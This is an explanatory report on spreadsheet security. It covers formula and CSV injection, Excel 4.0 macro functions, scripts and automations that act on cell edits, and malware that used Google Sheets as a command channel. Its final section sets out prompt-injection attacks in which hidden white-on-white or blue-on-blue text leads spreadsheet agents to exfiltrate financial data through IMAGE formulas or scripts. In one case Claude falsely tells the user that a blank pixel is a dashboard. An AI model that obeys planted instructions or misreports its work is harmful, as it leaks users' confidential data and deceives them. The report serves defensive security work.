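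Microsoft's *Working with Excel 4.0 macros* confirms that Excel still supports them. To run one, a user has to enable Excel 4.0 macros in the Trust Center, choose a setting that lets VBA macros run, and make sure Excel doesn't block macro sheets as a file type. An agent that produces whole files could include a macro sheet, but its macros would run only if the recipient had already chosen these settings.

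| Feature | In an ordinary cell | On a macro sheet |
|---|---|---|
| DDE request | Works with running programs; launching is off by default | Works, under the same DDE settings |
| RTD | Works if the component is installed | Not needed |
| CALL | Disabled | Works if Excel 4.0 macros are on |
| REGISTER.ID | Disabled in 2000; current documentation says it works | Works if Excel 4.0 macros are on |
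| FOPEN, FREAD, FWRITE, EXEC | Never valid | Work if Excel 4.0 macros are on |

Excel 4.0 macro functions normally work only on macro sheets, but some that return information also work in a defined name, which an ordinary worksheet cell can then use. For example, FILES returns the names of the files in a folder. An agent that can edit names could define a harmless-looking name that calls FILES and display the list in a cell, although Excel can block such names when Excel 4.0 macros are disabled.

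EVALUATE also works in a defined name. It calculates text as a formula, which no ordinary worksheet function can do. Where it is available, a workbook can assemble a call to WEBSERVICE from fragments, and a search of the formulas for "WEBSERVICE" will find nothing. A reviewer should therefore look for EVALUATE, including in hidden names.

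## How exported text becomes a formula

A formula does nothing until it is in a cell, but an attacker can put one there without having access to the spreadsheet. Typing it into a website form can be enough if an employee later exports the answers and opens them in Excel. Security testers call this CSV injection, or formula injection.

### From a web form to a cell

Suppose a gym has an online sign-up form, and a new member types =6*7 into the field for an employer. The website stores the four characters in a text column of its database, where they do nothing. At the end of the month, the manager exports the member list as a CSV file. One line reads:

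`118,Anna Berg,=6*7,25.00`

The manager opens the file in Excel, and the employer column displays 42.

The database stored the employer in a text column. A CSV file can't record column types, so the text =6*7 and the formula =6*7 look identical in it. Excel has to infer the type of each value, which is usually helpful because it turns 25.00 into a number that the manager can add up. But it can also strip the leading zero from a phone number, and LibreOffice's *Text Import* recommends setting such columns to Text during import.

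### Quotation marks and leading characters

Quotation marks in a CSV file keep a cell's contents together, but they don't mark the contents as text. They make "Berg, Anna" one cell instead of two split at the comma. The spreadsheet program removes the marks before deciding what the cell contains, so a quoted =6*7 still displays 42.

Developers have relied on quotation marks anyway. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File*, a public list of flaws of this kind, includes a 2026 report on the personal finance program Actual, whose command-line tool put quotation marks around any value that contained a comma, a quotation mark or a line break. This follows the CSV format but doesn't stop a spreadsheet from treating a value as a formula.

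OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a guide from a nonprofit that works on web security, names six characters that should not start a cell. Harmless entries can start with any of them:

| First character | Harmless entry |
|---|---|
| Equals sign | The smiley =) |
| Plus sign | A phone number with a country code |
| Minus sign | A negative number |
| At sign | A social media handle |
| Tab | Text pasted from a table |
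| Carriage return | A comment that begins with an empty line |

Spreadsheet programs treat these characters differently. Häcker (2021), in *Add option to CSV import to disable formula injection*, reported that LibreOffice Calc silently adds an equals sign and evaluates -3+2 when a user types it, but leaves it as text when it appears in a CSV file. The exporting website usually can't determine which program will open the file.

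Checking the first character of each entry isn't enough. If someone enters `Berg,=6*7` and a website exports it without quotation marks, the comma splits the entry into two cells, and the second starts with an equals sign. OWASP therefore tells developers to handle separators and quotation marks too. In many countries Excel expects semicolons instead of commas, so a semicolon that is harmless on the developer's computer can start a new cell on the recipient's.

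### What an injected formula can do today

OWASP lists three consequences of CSV injection, and each now depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't control.

| Consequence | What it needs today |
|---|---|
| Taking over the computer through a flaw in the spreadsheet program | An unpatched program; OWASP's example is the OpenOffice flaw from 2014 |
| Taking over the computer because the user ignores warnings | Desktop Excel on Windows with DDE server launch turned on, and a user who accepts the prompts |
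| Sending out the contents of this or another open spreadsheet | A function that contacts a server, and usually a click or a permission |

The third is the most realistic under default settings. The attacker has to write the formula without seeing the file, so they must guess which cells are worth sending. Guessing is easy if the website runs open-source software, since anyone can look up the order of the exported columns. Reading from another open spreadsheet is harder because the formula has to name that file.

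Some reports demonstrate command execution by first changing the victim's settings. In August 2025, a tester reported a flaw in UnoPim, a program for managing product catalogs, and ran a command from an exported file with Office 2021 on Windows 11. The instructions, reproduced by GCVE, include a step for Office 2021 or later: opening the Trust Center and turning on DDE server launch. The test proved that UnoPim exported formulas unchanged, but not that a recipient with default settings was in danger of running commands. The tester also recommended quotation marks as a defense for some fields, which would not have helped in Excel.

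Microsoft has turned off program launches through DDE by default. UnoPim's record mentions this setting and rates the flaw as low severity. According to the record for a similar flaw in MaxKB, an AI assistant for companies, an exported chat history could run code through DDE, but that record omits the default setting.

### What the records count

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalog of software weaknesses, lists this flaw as CWE-1236. By late October 2026, GCVE had 440 records in the category, and cve.yack.one's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* counted 319 at about the same time. The second list includes only flaws with a CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, while GCVE can list the same flaw several times. For example, GCVE lists a flaw in OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, under its CVE number and again as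 a record from GitHub.

Both figures count records, not attacks. Most of these records describe a program that exports formulas unchanged, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Some are in the wrong category, including one about a memory error in the hardware diagnostics program AIDA64.

The records show that attackers can put formulas in many places. In Thelia, which is software for online shops, visitors without an account could inject one into exports through the checkout or newsletter fields. In OpenClaw, a participant's display name or the first message of a session could end up in an export. Snipe-IT, a program for tracking office equipment, exported the text that each user's browser sends to identify itself. Users can set that text to anything.

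A typical case from 2026 involves wger, an open-source program for gyms and fitness training. Any member, even one who had just registered, could enter a formula as a first or last name. The program stored the formula and copied it unchanged into the member list that administrators export. GitLab's *wger* (2026) dates the advisory about this flaw to May 6.

Corgea's *wger* reproduces the full advisory. The tester gave one account a first name that was really a HYPERLINK formula, which would display the word "click" and include the content of cell A1 in its link. The tester exported the list twice from a trainer's account and found the formula intact in the file both times. An administrator would still have to click the link before any data left the computer. The exported list starts with a header row, so this link would probably have sent only a column heading, but an attacker could pick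 a cell with another member's email address instead. The formula could stay in the database for months before someone exported the list.

The advisory rates the flaw 7.4 out of 10 (high), while VulnCheck's *wger before 2.6 CSV Formula Injection via member export* rates it 4.8 (medium). The scores differ on whether the flaw endangers the website itself. VulnCheck's score is based on no harm to wger and limited harm to other systems, while the advisory's is based on a serious loss of confidential data.

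### Who should fix it

Google doesn't accept reports of CSV injection from security researchers. In *CSV formula injection*, Google says that CSV files are just text, that only some of the applications that open them evaluate formulas, and that the fix belongs in those applications. OWASP notes that quite a few other bug bounty programs, which pay researchers for finding flaws, also exclude CSV injection.

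Archer's *Applies to formula injection into CSV files* (2020) takes the same position for a business application. Someone still obtained a CVE number for such a flaw in Archer in 2025, and GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-50572* (2025) marks it as disputed because the supplier rejects it. DokuWiki's developers also denied that a 2018 report described a security problem in their wiki software. GCVE marks its record of that report as disputed too, though the record still carries a "critical" rating.

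The opposing argument is that users get hurt regardless of whose fault it is. In a discussion hosted by Mozilla around 2014, one developer of the bug tracker Bugzilla called the problem an issue in Excel and its competitors. Another replied that those programs are very common and Bugzilla's users have them, so the combination of Bugzilla and a spreadsheet program can cause harm and counts as a security bug. The developers seem to have decided to help without accepting the blame.

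Website developers also pass responsibility to the code they build on. In *CSV/Formula Injection vulnerability in Buttons extension*, a developer explained that a downstream project received a CVE for a flaw in the export button of DataTables, a library that displays tables on web pages.

Google is right about the format, but Excel's warnings are a weak substitute for a fix. Kettle pointed out in 2014 that users may trust a file despite the warnings because it came from an internal application, and Archer concedes this.

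LibreOffice has tried a stronger fix, released in version 7.3. Rathke (2021), in *core.git*, added an "Evaluate formulas" option to the import dialog and left it off by default for CSV files, so an entry such as =6*7 stays text. In the forum thread *quote-equalSign convention gone from Calc 7.3.2.2 on Linux?*, a user who relied on formulas in CSV files was surprised that they had stopped working, then learned that ticking the box restored them.

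That is a small drawback compared with protecting users from every careless exporter at once, which suggests that the spreadsheet program is the better place for the fix. But according to the essay *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection*, spreadsheet programs probably won't all change, since Excel has to support millions of existing spreadsheets. As long as many of a website's customers open its exports in Excel, the website has good reason to make those exports safe, even if it is right that the spreadsheet program is to blame.

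### What the defenses cost

The most common defense is to put an apostrophe in front of a dangerous entry. When a user types an apostrophe at the start of a cell, Excel hides it and treats the rest as text. But in a file, the apostrophe is an ordinary character. When Reiņikovs (2025, *how to handle equals sign ?*) wrote `'==` to a workbook with the openpyxl library, Excel displayed the apostrophe until Reiņikovs re-entered the cell.

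The apostrophe does more damage to negative numbers. Suppose a shop exports two payments and a refund:

| Entry | Without the defense | With an apostrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 100 | 100 |
| Refund | -30 | '-30 |
| Payment | 50 | 50 |
| SUM | 120 | 150 |

SUM ignores text, so it leaves the refund out of the total without showing an error message. OWASP's full procedure adds an apostrophe to every cell, which would reduce the total to 0.

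An exporter can avoid this by leaving values stored as numbers unchanged, since they can't contain a function call. The wger advisory's proposed patch converts every value to text before checking its first character. This is harmless for names, but the advisory also suggests applying the check to all future fields, where it would affect negative numbers.

Apostrophes also cause trouble when another program reads the file. Archer's main objection is that a changed value looks like a new one when someone imports the file again. This can create duplicate records or add false changes to an audit history.

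Other defenses delete or refuse the text. *Bug 40579* (2025) describes a patch to the library management system Koha that empties any imported cell that looks like a formula, including any that starts with a plus or minus sign. According to the patch notes, this maintains "data integrity", but if the filter works as described, it would erase negative numbers. Refusing formula characters when the user enters them is safer for some fields, such as the label of a work project, which doesn't need an equals sign. It would not suit international phone numbers, which need a plus sign.

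Even a good defense fails on exports it doesn't cover. According to cve.yack.one, MaxKB's developers fixed one export function but missed the same mistake in the function for chat histories. Attackers could also bypass some defenses, including an option in the conversion library json-2-csv that was meant to prevent CSV injection.

### Why a real workbook file is not always safer

Exporting to .xlsx should keep text from becoming a formula, without altering the data, if the library that writes the file marks the cell as text. Kimai's *Formula Injection via tag names in XLSX export* describes how users of its time-tracking program could create a tag called =SUM(54+51) and attach it to their working hours. Kimai passed the tag to the OpenSpout library as ordinary text, but OpenSpout turned any text starting with an equals sign into a formula, so the tag became a formula in the administrator's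 workbook.

This is in one respect worse than a CSV file. LibreOffice can import =6*7 from a CSV file as text because the file doesn't specify whether the value is text or a formula, but this workbook explicitly marks the cell as a formula. Kimai fixed the flaw in version 2.54.0 by making OpenSpout write all text as text cells, and it also banned the dangerous characters from tag names.

The libraries openpyxl and XlsxWriter also turn such text into formulas by default, which can damage a file even without an attack. When Reiņikovs wrote == to a cell with openpyxl, Excel reported an error on opening the workbook and cleared the cell. PS (2019) had similar trouble with ordinary data and avoided it by switching off the conversion in XlsxWriter (*Deactivate formula evaluation in openpyxl?*).

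### When software or an agent writes the cells

When a program writes text to a live spreadsheet, the text can likewise be stored as is or interpreted. The Google Sheets API calls these modes RAW and USER_ENTERED. USER_ENTERED is riskier but useful to developers because, according to Google's *Read & write cell values*, it also converts "Mar 1 2016" to a date and "$100.15" to an amount of money, while RAW leaves both as text. Values that a program sends as numbers are stored as numbers in either mode.

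Software built on top of a spreadsheet service often makes this choice for the developer:

| Software | Default for text starting with an equals sign | How to keep it as text |
|---|---|---|
| Google Sheets API | None; each write must choose | Choose RAW |
| SheetDB, a service for editing Google Sheets | Formula | Choose RAW |
| CData's connector for Excel Online | Formula | Turn off AllowFormula |
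| XlsxWriter | Formula | Turn off strings_to_formulas |

SheetDB treats any mode other than RAW as USER_ENTERED, so if a developer misspells RAW, the service enables formulas and reports no error (*Value render & input options*). CData (2025) also leaves formulas on by default. LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents, lets the agent's developer choose between Google's RAW and USER_ENTERED modes.

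Suppose a company asks a spreadsheet agent to copy customer messages into a sheet, and the agent's tool uses USER_ENTERED. If a message starts with an equals sign, it becomes a formula in the company's workbook, even though no CSV file was involved. The agent only has to copy the message accurately. In prompt injection, the agent follows an instruction in the message. Here it doesn't, so training it to ignore such instructions wouldn't help.

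An agent can also activate text that was previously safe. If a program has stored =6*7 with RAW, the cell displays that text, and an agent that reads the cell receives the same text. If the agent only sorts the rows and writes them back with USER_ENTERED, the text becomes a formula and the cell displays 42.

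## Scripts, automations and people that act on a sheet

A cell can affect the outside world even if every formula in the workbook is harmless, because a script, an online service or a person may read the cell and act on it. For example, when an agent writes "Paid" next to an invoice, the host application only stores the word, but a company automation that monitors the column may send the customer a receipt a few minutes later.

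### Google Apps Script

Apps Script lets users program Google Sheets in JavaScript. A user opens the script editor from a spreadsheet's Extensions menu and saves code that is attached to that spreadsheet. According to Google, anyone who can edit the spreadsheet can also edit the code. People with view-only access can't open the editor, but if they copy the spreadsheet, they get its scripts too.

The code can add new functions to the formula language. Google's example is a function called DOUBLE, which any cell can then call with =DOUBLE(A1). A custom function can read the spreadsheet, but it can only return values to its own cell and to empty cells next to it. It can't open other spreadsheets and must finish within 30 seconds. It runs as an anonymous user, so it can't access anyone's email or files and never prompts users to authorize it.

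A custom function can fetch web pages and connect to databases. One called DOUBLE, for example, could send its input to a server before returning twice the number. Listing the functions in a workbook shows whether any built-in ones contact a server, but a reviewer also has to read the script to find out whether a custom function does.

An agent that can only edit cells can call an existing custom function by writing a formula, or run it again by changing a cell that the formula refers to. It can't change the function's code, which is in a separate editor. Some agents can do more than edit cells. According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT for Google Sheets could run privileged scripts.

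Scripts that a user starts from a menu can do more, because they run with that user's permissions. Google scans the code for the services it needs, such as Gmail, and asks the user to authorize them. It asks again if a later change adds a new service. So if a script already has permission to send email, a colleague can apparently change the recipient without triggering another authorization request.

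### Office Scripts

Office Scripts are Microsoft's equivalent for Excel. Users need a commercial or educational Microsoft 365 license, although Microsoft's *Office Scripts file storage and ownership* mentions a preview for personal and family subscriptions. Administrators can turn the feature off for the whole organization or allow it only for certain groups.

An Office Script is stored separately from the workbook file, by default in its author's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. Sharing the script only links it to the workbook. Anyone who can edit the workbook can then run the script, according to Microsoft's *Sharing Office Scripts in Excel*, and gets the author's later changes automatically. A permission dialog appears the first time someone runs a colleague's script, and again after the colleague updates it. Excel's edit history attributes the script's changes to the person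 who ran it, even if that person never read the code.

Microsoft's *Differences between Office Scripts and VBA macros* explains that an Office Script can access the workbook but not the computer, and can't use the sign-in of the person running it. VBA macros have the same access to the desktop as Excel itself, which makes them more dangerous. Office now blocks them in downloaded files and email attachments, as Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes.

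An Office Script can call web services when someone runs it from Excel, and Microsoft warns that this may expose sensitive data. The calls fail if the script is stored on a SharePoint site, where teams share files, or if Power Automate, Microsoft's automation service, starts the script. But Power Automate can make web requests itself, so a script can still return data for a later step in the automation to send.

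Office Scripts run only when a user or a Power Automate flow starts them, so an agent's edit can't start one directly. The agent can still change the cells that a script will read the next time it runs.

### Python in Excel

Python in Excel puts code in a cell, inside the PY function. Anyone who can edit the workbook and has a suitable subscription can write this code. Microsoft's *Introduction to Python in Excel* says the calculations run in Microsoft's cloud, so the data in the cells that the code reads leaves the user's computer.

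Microsoft designed Python in Excel on the assumption that all the code is malicious. According to Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel*, each workbook gets an isolated container, which Microsoft destroys after use. The code can write to the container's disk and run operating system commands there, but it has no network access and can't reach the user's computer or account. It can read only the cells and data connections that the formula refers to, and it can return values or images but not formulas or macros.

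Other formulas can still send out what the Python code returns. For example, the code could summarize a confidential table in a short string, and a WEBSERVICE formula in another cell could send that string to a server.

Excel doesn't run Python formulas in Protected View. Outside Protected View, Excel shows no special warning about Python by default, but a Windows setting can add a warning or block the formulas completely.

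| Code | Who can write it | Whose permissions it uses | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps Script custom function | Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet | An anonymous user's | Yes |
| Apps Script started from a menu | Anyone who can edit the spreadsheet | The person at the keyboard's | Yes |
| Office Script | Its author, or a team if it is on SharePoint | Nobody's account; it can access only the workbook | Only when run from Excel, and not from SharePoint |
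| Python in Excel | Anyone who can edit the workbook and has a suitable subscription | Nobody's account; it can read only the data in its references | No |

### Which edits start a script

Apps Script code can also run without anyone starting it. A trigger is a rule that runs a script after an event, such as a user opening the spreadsheet. Google's *Simple Triggers* describes the most basic kind. For example, Sheets runs a function named onEdit in the attached code when a user changes a cell's value. Google's example adds a note to the cell with the time of the change.

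Nobody has to authorize a simple trigger, so Google restricts what it can do. It can change its own spreadsheet but can't open other files or send email. A table in Google's add-on documentation shows that onEdit can't make web requests either. onEdit also queues only two events at a time, so it may miss edits if a user makes many in quick succession.

An installable trigger doesn't have these restrictions, but a user has to set it up and authorize it. It then runs with that user's permissions, even when someone else's edit starts it. Google (2014) extended installable triggers to add-ons, so the code that responds to an event may come from an outside company.

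A trigger that runs with its creator's permissions can give those permissions to everyone who can edit the spreadsheet. Suppose a finance manager sets up a trigger that sends email from their account. A junior colleague with edit access can change the attached code, and the next edit to the spreadsheet can run the new version with the manager's permissions. Google's rules don't require another authorization as long as the code uses no new services.

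According to Google's guide, "Script executions and API requests don't cause triggers to run." The onEdit trigger runs when a person types "Paid" in a cell, but not when an agent writes the same word through the Sheets API. It would presumably also run if an agent typed into the sheet through a web browser, because Sheets would receive the same keystrokes as from a person.

The rule is less certain for onChange, an installable trigger that responds to changes in a spreadsheet. In the forum thread *Triggering onChange event in google script with Sheets API*, a developer reported that API edits started it only in spreadsheets using a newer version of the script engine, but had found no official documentation of this. Justin Rankin replied in July 2022 that API edits would start neither onChange nor onEdit. Anyone who relies on the difference as a safeguard should test it in their own spreadsheet.

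Even where the rule holds, it often only delays the effect. A time-driven trigger runs on a schedule, regardless of who changed the sheet, and its script can read whatever an agent has written. A person can also start the script later. Suppose a trigger emails a receipt when a bookkeeper marks an invoice as paid. If an agent replaces the customer's email address through the API, no email goes out until the bookkeeper types "Paid" the next day, and the receipt then goes to the wrong address.

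### Automation services

Many companies use an online service instead of writing their own scripts. The user connects a spreadsheet and another account to the service, then chooses what happens when the spreadsheet changes. For example, Zapier's *Elastic Email + Google Sheets* describes a template that sends an email whenever someone adds or changes a row. Other automations create a customer record or a task.

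In Google's Workspace Studio, a flow can similarly start when a value changes in a chosen row or column, according to the *Guide to Starters & Steps in Workspace Studio*. The flow can then draft a reply, send a notification or pass information to another company's app. Google warns that steps involving outside apps can share data from the user's account, such as the contents of emails.

Some services find changes by checking the sheet regularly. Workato's *Google Sheets* describes a trigger that checks for new or changed rows at most once every five minutes and monitors up to 10,000 rows. A service that compares the current rows with earlier ones should detect an API edit as easily as a typed one, but it could miss a value that changes and then reverts between checks.

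| How the cell changes | Simple onEdit trigger | Time-driven script | Service that checks rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types in it | Runs | Can read the new value at its next run | Should detect the change at its next check |
| A program writes to it through the Sheets API | Doesn't run | Can read the new value at its next run | Should detect the change at its next check |
| A script writes to it | Doesn't run | Can read the new value at its next run | Should detect the change at its next check |

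Zapier explains that the TODAY function doesn't trigger an automation, because its value updates automatically and not through a change to other cells. This suggests that a formula can trigger an automation when somebody edits a cell the formula depends on. An agent could then trigger an email by changing a number on another sheet, without touching the row that the service monitors.

### From a changed row to an email

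Mailmeteor, which makes an email add-on for Google Sheets, gives the example of sending a payment confirmation when a user marks an invoice as paid. Suppose a company builds the same automation with a service that checks for changed rows. Its sheet contains two unpaid invoices:

| Row | Invoice | Customer | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1041 | Berg | $1,200 | Sent |
| 8 | 1042 | Costa | $1,350 | Sent |

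The company's bank statement shows a payment of $1,350 from Costa. A user asks an agent to update the invoices, but the agent marks the wrong row:

1. The agent writes "Paid" in the status column of row 7.
2. At its next check, the service finds that row 7 has changed.
3. The row meets the condition that the company set, which is that the status is "Paid".
4. The service takes Berg's email address and the amount from the row and sends a confirmation from the company's account.

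Berg now has written confirmation of a payment that never happened. The user can quickly correct row 7, but the email has already gone out. If the automation also updates the accounting system, someone has to correct the error there too.

The company gave the service, not the agent, permission to send email, but the agent could use that permission by writing in the status column. Similarly, if an automation pays every supplier whose status is "Approved", anyone who can write in that column can make the company pay. Changing the bank account number in a row that somebody else is about to approve would be even worse.

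The agent can therefore cause effects that a list of its own tools doesn't show. A reviewer also needs to know which scripts and services read the sheet, and much of that information is outside the workbook. Office Scripts are stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, and an outside service's automations are stored in that service.

### Formulas that call a language model

Every major spreadsheet platform has added AI features in the past two years, according to PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*. Some are functions for ordinary cells, called COPILOT in Excel and AI in Google Sheets. The user writes an instruction in plain language and can add a cell or range for the model to read. For example, a user might ask whether the message in B2 requests a refund, and the model's answer becomes the value of the cell containing the formula.

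Both functions started with limited access to data. When Microsoft released COPILOT to testers in August 2025, it could use the model's general knowledge and the cells in the formula, but not live web pages or the company's other documents. Microsoft allowed 100 calls every ten minutes and 300 an hour. At that rate, classifying 1,000 messages with one formula each would take more than three hours, although a single formula can cover a whole range. Microsoft advised against using the function for calculations or work that had to be accurate or reproducible. Google's function also read only the range in the formula. At launch, it could fill up to 200 cells at a time, after the user clicked a button.

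Narrow access limits the data a prompt injection can expose, but the injection can still make the model return a wrong answer. For example, a customer could write a message instructing the model to classify it as an approved refund. If the model complies, the function returns only a few words of text, but an automation that reads that column may then issue the refund.

### A spreadsheet as a message channel

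People or programs that can read and write the same spreadsheet can use it to exchange messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) describes how an espionage group did this with malware called GRIDTIDE. Google suspects the group has links to China. By February 18, 2026, Google had confirmed 53 victims in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and government organizations.

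The malware ran on a victim's computer and connected to the attackers' own spreadsheet through the Sheets API. It first cleared columns A to Z in the first 1,000 rows, which removed anything left over from an earlier session. It then used different cells for different purposes:

| Cells | Contents |
|---|---|
| V1 | A description of the victim's computer, including the username and operating system |
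| A1 | The attackers' command, then the malware's status report |
| A2 and below | Files and the output of commands |

The malware checked cell A1 for a command every second. After 120 checks without one, it waited a random five to ten minutes between checks, probably to attract less attention. It carried out any command it found and replaced the text in A1 with a report of success or an error. The attackers could also put a file in column A for the malware to save on the victim's computer. The malware could copy files from that computer into the column in 45-kilobyte pieces, so a 10-megabyte file would take up about 220 cells.

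The GRIDTIDE malware used the Google Sheets API as any other program would, without exploiting a flaw in Sheets, so its traffic looked like normal office work. Google suggests searching for non-browser programs that connect to certain parts of the API. A company that uses spreadsheet agents would have to tell them apart from the malware in the results.

The spreadsheet only carried the messages. The attackers first had to break into each computer and install the malware, and Google doesn't know how they got in during this campaign. The text in A1 had an effect only because the malware read the cell and carried out the command in it.

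A spreadsheet agent already reads cells and acts on their text, so part of this arrangement exists without any malware. An outsider who can edit a sheet the agent uses can leave a prompt injection in one cell and later collect the agent's answer from another. Two agents that share a sheet could exchange messages in the same way. Neither case requires an external-data function, and a firewall that lets the agent contact only Google would not stop either one. The actions the agent could take in response would still depend on its tools.

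### When people act on a wrong number

A wrong number can also cause harm when a person believes it. Tyszkiewicz mentions two well-known cases, one at JPMorgan Chase and one in research on government debt. In both, the spreadsheet error explains only part of what happened.

In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called the London trader who held them the "London Whale" because the positions were so large. The bank monitored the risk with value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January 2012, it introduced a new value-at-risk model that ran in a series of Excel spreadsheets, and employees copied data from one to the next by hand.

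The bank's internal investigation, published in 2013, found that one of the spreadsheet's calculations divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10. Dividing by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the error made every change look half as large.

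A US Senate investigation reported that the new model reduced the estimated risk from $132 million to $66 million. The formula accounts for at most part of that reduction, because the new model also used a different method. The lower estimate brought the trading unit back within a limit it had exceeded. During the first three months of 2012, the face value of its positions grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

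The bank's investigators did not say what share of the loss was due to the formula. Traders chose the positions, and managers let them continue although other risk measures also exceeded their limits. The error helps explain why the bank didn't act sooner, but not why the trades lost money.

*Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported average growth of −0.1% a year in advanced economies whose government debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. In 2013, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin examined the original spreadsheet and calculated an average of 2.2% instead.

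One formula covered rows 30 to 44, but the data continued to row 49, so it left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The critics calculated that this lowered the average by 0.3 percentage points, about an eighth of the total difference of 2.3 points.

Most of the difference came from missing years of data and from Reinhart and Rogoff's decision to give each country the same weight, however many years it had spent in the high-debt group. New Zealand's single year, with growth of −7.6%, therefore counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 years, with average growth of 2.4%. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong but defended their weighting.

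A spreadsheet agent could make the same kind of mistake without editing a formula. If it adds five countries below the range that an average covers, the formula may leave them out, and the result can still look plausible to the person who uses it.

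## What attacks on spreadsheet agents have shown

In demonstrations by PromptArmor, three commercial spreadsheet agents sent a user's confidential figures to an attacker's server. Each time, the user had imported a table with instructions in hidden text, and the agent followed them. Other testers have made AI systems give wrong answers about a spreadsheet, sometimes without hidden instructions.

### Claude for Excel

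PromptArmor first attacked Claude for Excel on November 18, 2025, while the add-in was in private beta. The add-in then ran only on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to Anthropic, users couldn't switch models.

The tester played a user building a financial model who wanted to compare the company's growth with that of the rest of its industry. The user copied a table of industry statistics from an outside source into a second sheet. The table also contained instructions in blue text on a blue background, which a person would easily miss but Claude could read like any other cell.

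The attacker didn't openly ask Claude to steal anything. The hidden text described a private tool that could supposedly turn spreadsheet data into pictures. To use it, Claude had to write an IMAGE formula with the attacker's web address and put a summary of the spreadsheet at the end of the address. Claude was to do this whenever the user asked for a visualization. The attack then took five steps:

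1. The user asked Claude to summarize the financial model against the industry data and generate a visualization.
2. Claude asked for permission to "Add visualization". The approval prompt mentioned only that Claude wanted to set a cell range, and it didn't show the formula.
3. The user approved, and Claude wrote the IMAGE formula in A57, the first empty cell.
4. Excel requested the picture, and the attacker's server received the company's revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins as part of the address.
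5. The picture was a single white pixel, but Claude told the user that A57 now contained a professional financial dashboard.

The approval prompt correctly described the edit as setting a cell range, but the user couldn't see the web address, which was the only suspicious part. A user who has just asked for a visualization has good reason to approve a request to add one.

Claude had already read the financial model, so it could pick out and summarize the important figures. The attacker didn't have to guess which cells were worth sending, as they would with CSV injection.

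Claude typed those figures into the address as plain text, so the formula didn't need to refer to any confidential cell, and a reviewer looking for such references would have missed it. An address typed directly into the formula is limited to 255 characters, so the server probably received a short summary rather than the whole model.

In some runs, Claude accidentally destroyed the evidence of the attack. It wrote the IMAGE formula in L1, checked the cell before the picture had loaded, and mistook the delay for an error. It then tried again with an ordinary Excel chart, which covered L1 to L20 and replaced the formula. By then the attacker's server had received the data. The user got the chart they had asked for, and a search of the finished workbook for suspicious formulas would have found nothing in that cell.

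PromptArmor reported the attack to Anthropic and tested the add-in again on November 24, after its public release. Anthropic had added a warning for formulas that can contact outside servers. In the retest, the warning didn't always appear, and it didn't always show the full formula.

Anthropic had also made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. PromptArmor found it much more resistant, though not immune. Users could still choose Sonnet 4.5, and the original attack still worked with that model. The new release also let users upload files and images to the chat, which gave attackers another place to hide instructions.

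In its own tests, Anthropic found edge cases that included data leaks through formulas, web searches containing the data, and file access.

### Ramp's Sheets AI

Three months later, PromptArmor found almost the same weakness in Ramp's Sheets AI, a web spreadsheet with a built-in agent. Ramp, a financial technology company, makes both the agent and the host application.

PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a user who opens a confidential financial model, imports industry growth statistics into another tab and asks the agent to compare the two. The imported data contained instructions to the agent in white text on a white background. The agent put the attacker's address and figures from the financial model into an IMAGE formula, which sent the figures to the attacker's server.

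The main difference was that Ramp's agent could edit the spreadsheet without the user's approval, so users could notice the formula only after it had run. Claude had asked for approval first, which at least gave the user a chance to question why a visualization was going into a cell.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on February 19, 2026, and wrote again on February 27 and March 13. Ramp confirmed receipt on March 14 and said the first report had arrived while it was switching between disclosure programs. On March 16, Ramp announced that it had fixed the flaw that day.

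The fix came 25 days after the first report and two days after Ramp's first reply. PromptArmor doesn't say what Ramp changed. Ramp may have restricted what the agent writes, or stopped its spreadsheet from fetching pictures from unknown servers. PromptArmor also reports no retest, so the only evidence that the fix works is Ramp's own statement.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets

PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes a much larger theft. OpenAI's extension adds a chat sidebar to Google Sheets. When PromptArmor published the report on May 27, 2026, the extension had been available for less than a month and had more than 185,000 downloads.

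The attack also began with an imported sheet that contained instructions in white text. The user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the imported data into a financial model. But ChatGPT could run scripts as well as edit cells, and the hidden instructions led it to run a script that the attacker controlled. The script had the permissions the user had given the extension.

The script first sent the financial model to the attacker's server. The model contained a link to a budgeting spreadsheet, so the script opened that and sent it too. It kept searching the stolen data for links to more spreadsheets and took 12 workbooks in total.

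The user had turned off the extension's "Apply edits automatically" setting so that ChatGPT would ask first, but the script ran anyway. PromptArmor doesn't explain why, but the setting may have applied only to edits that ChatGPT made itself. The "stop" button didn't help either, because a script that had started ran until it finished.

An attacker could use the same access to trick the user directly. One script covered the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that could be used to record everything the user typed or persuade them to connect more of their apps. Another opened a pop-up to collect login details.

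One reader of the report objected that the demonstration made the attack too easy. In PromptArmor's example, the user tells ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet. This makes it less surprising that ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions, and the result may not apply to narrower requests. Still, people do receive templates that contain instructions, and a user who asks an agent to follow a workflow hasn't agreed to send 12 workbooks to an attacker.

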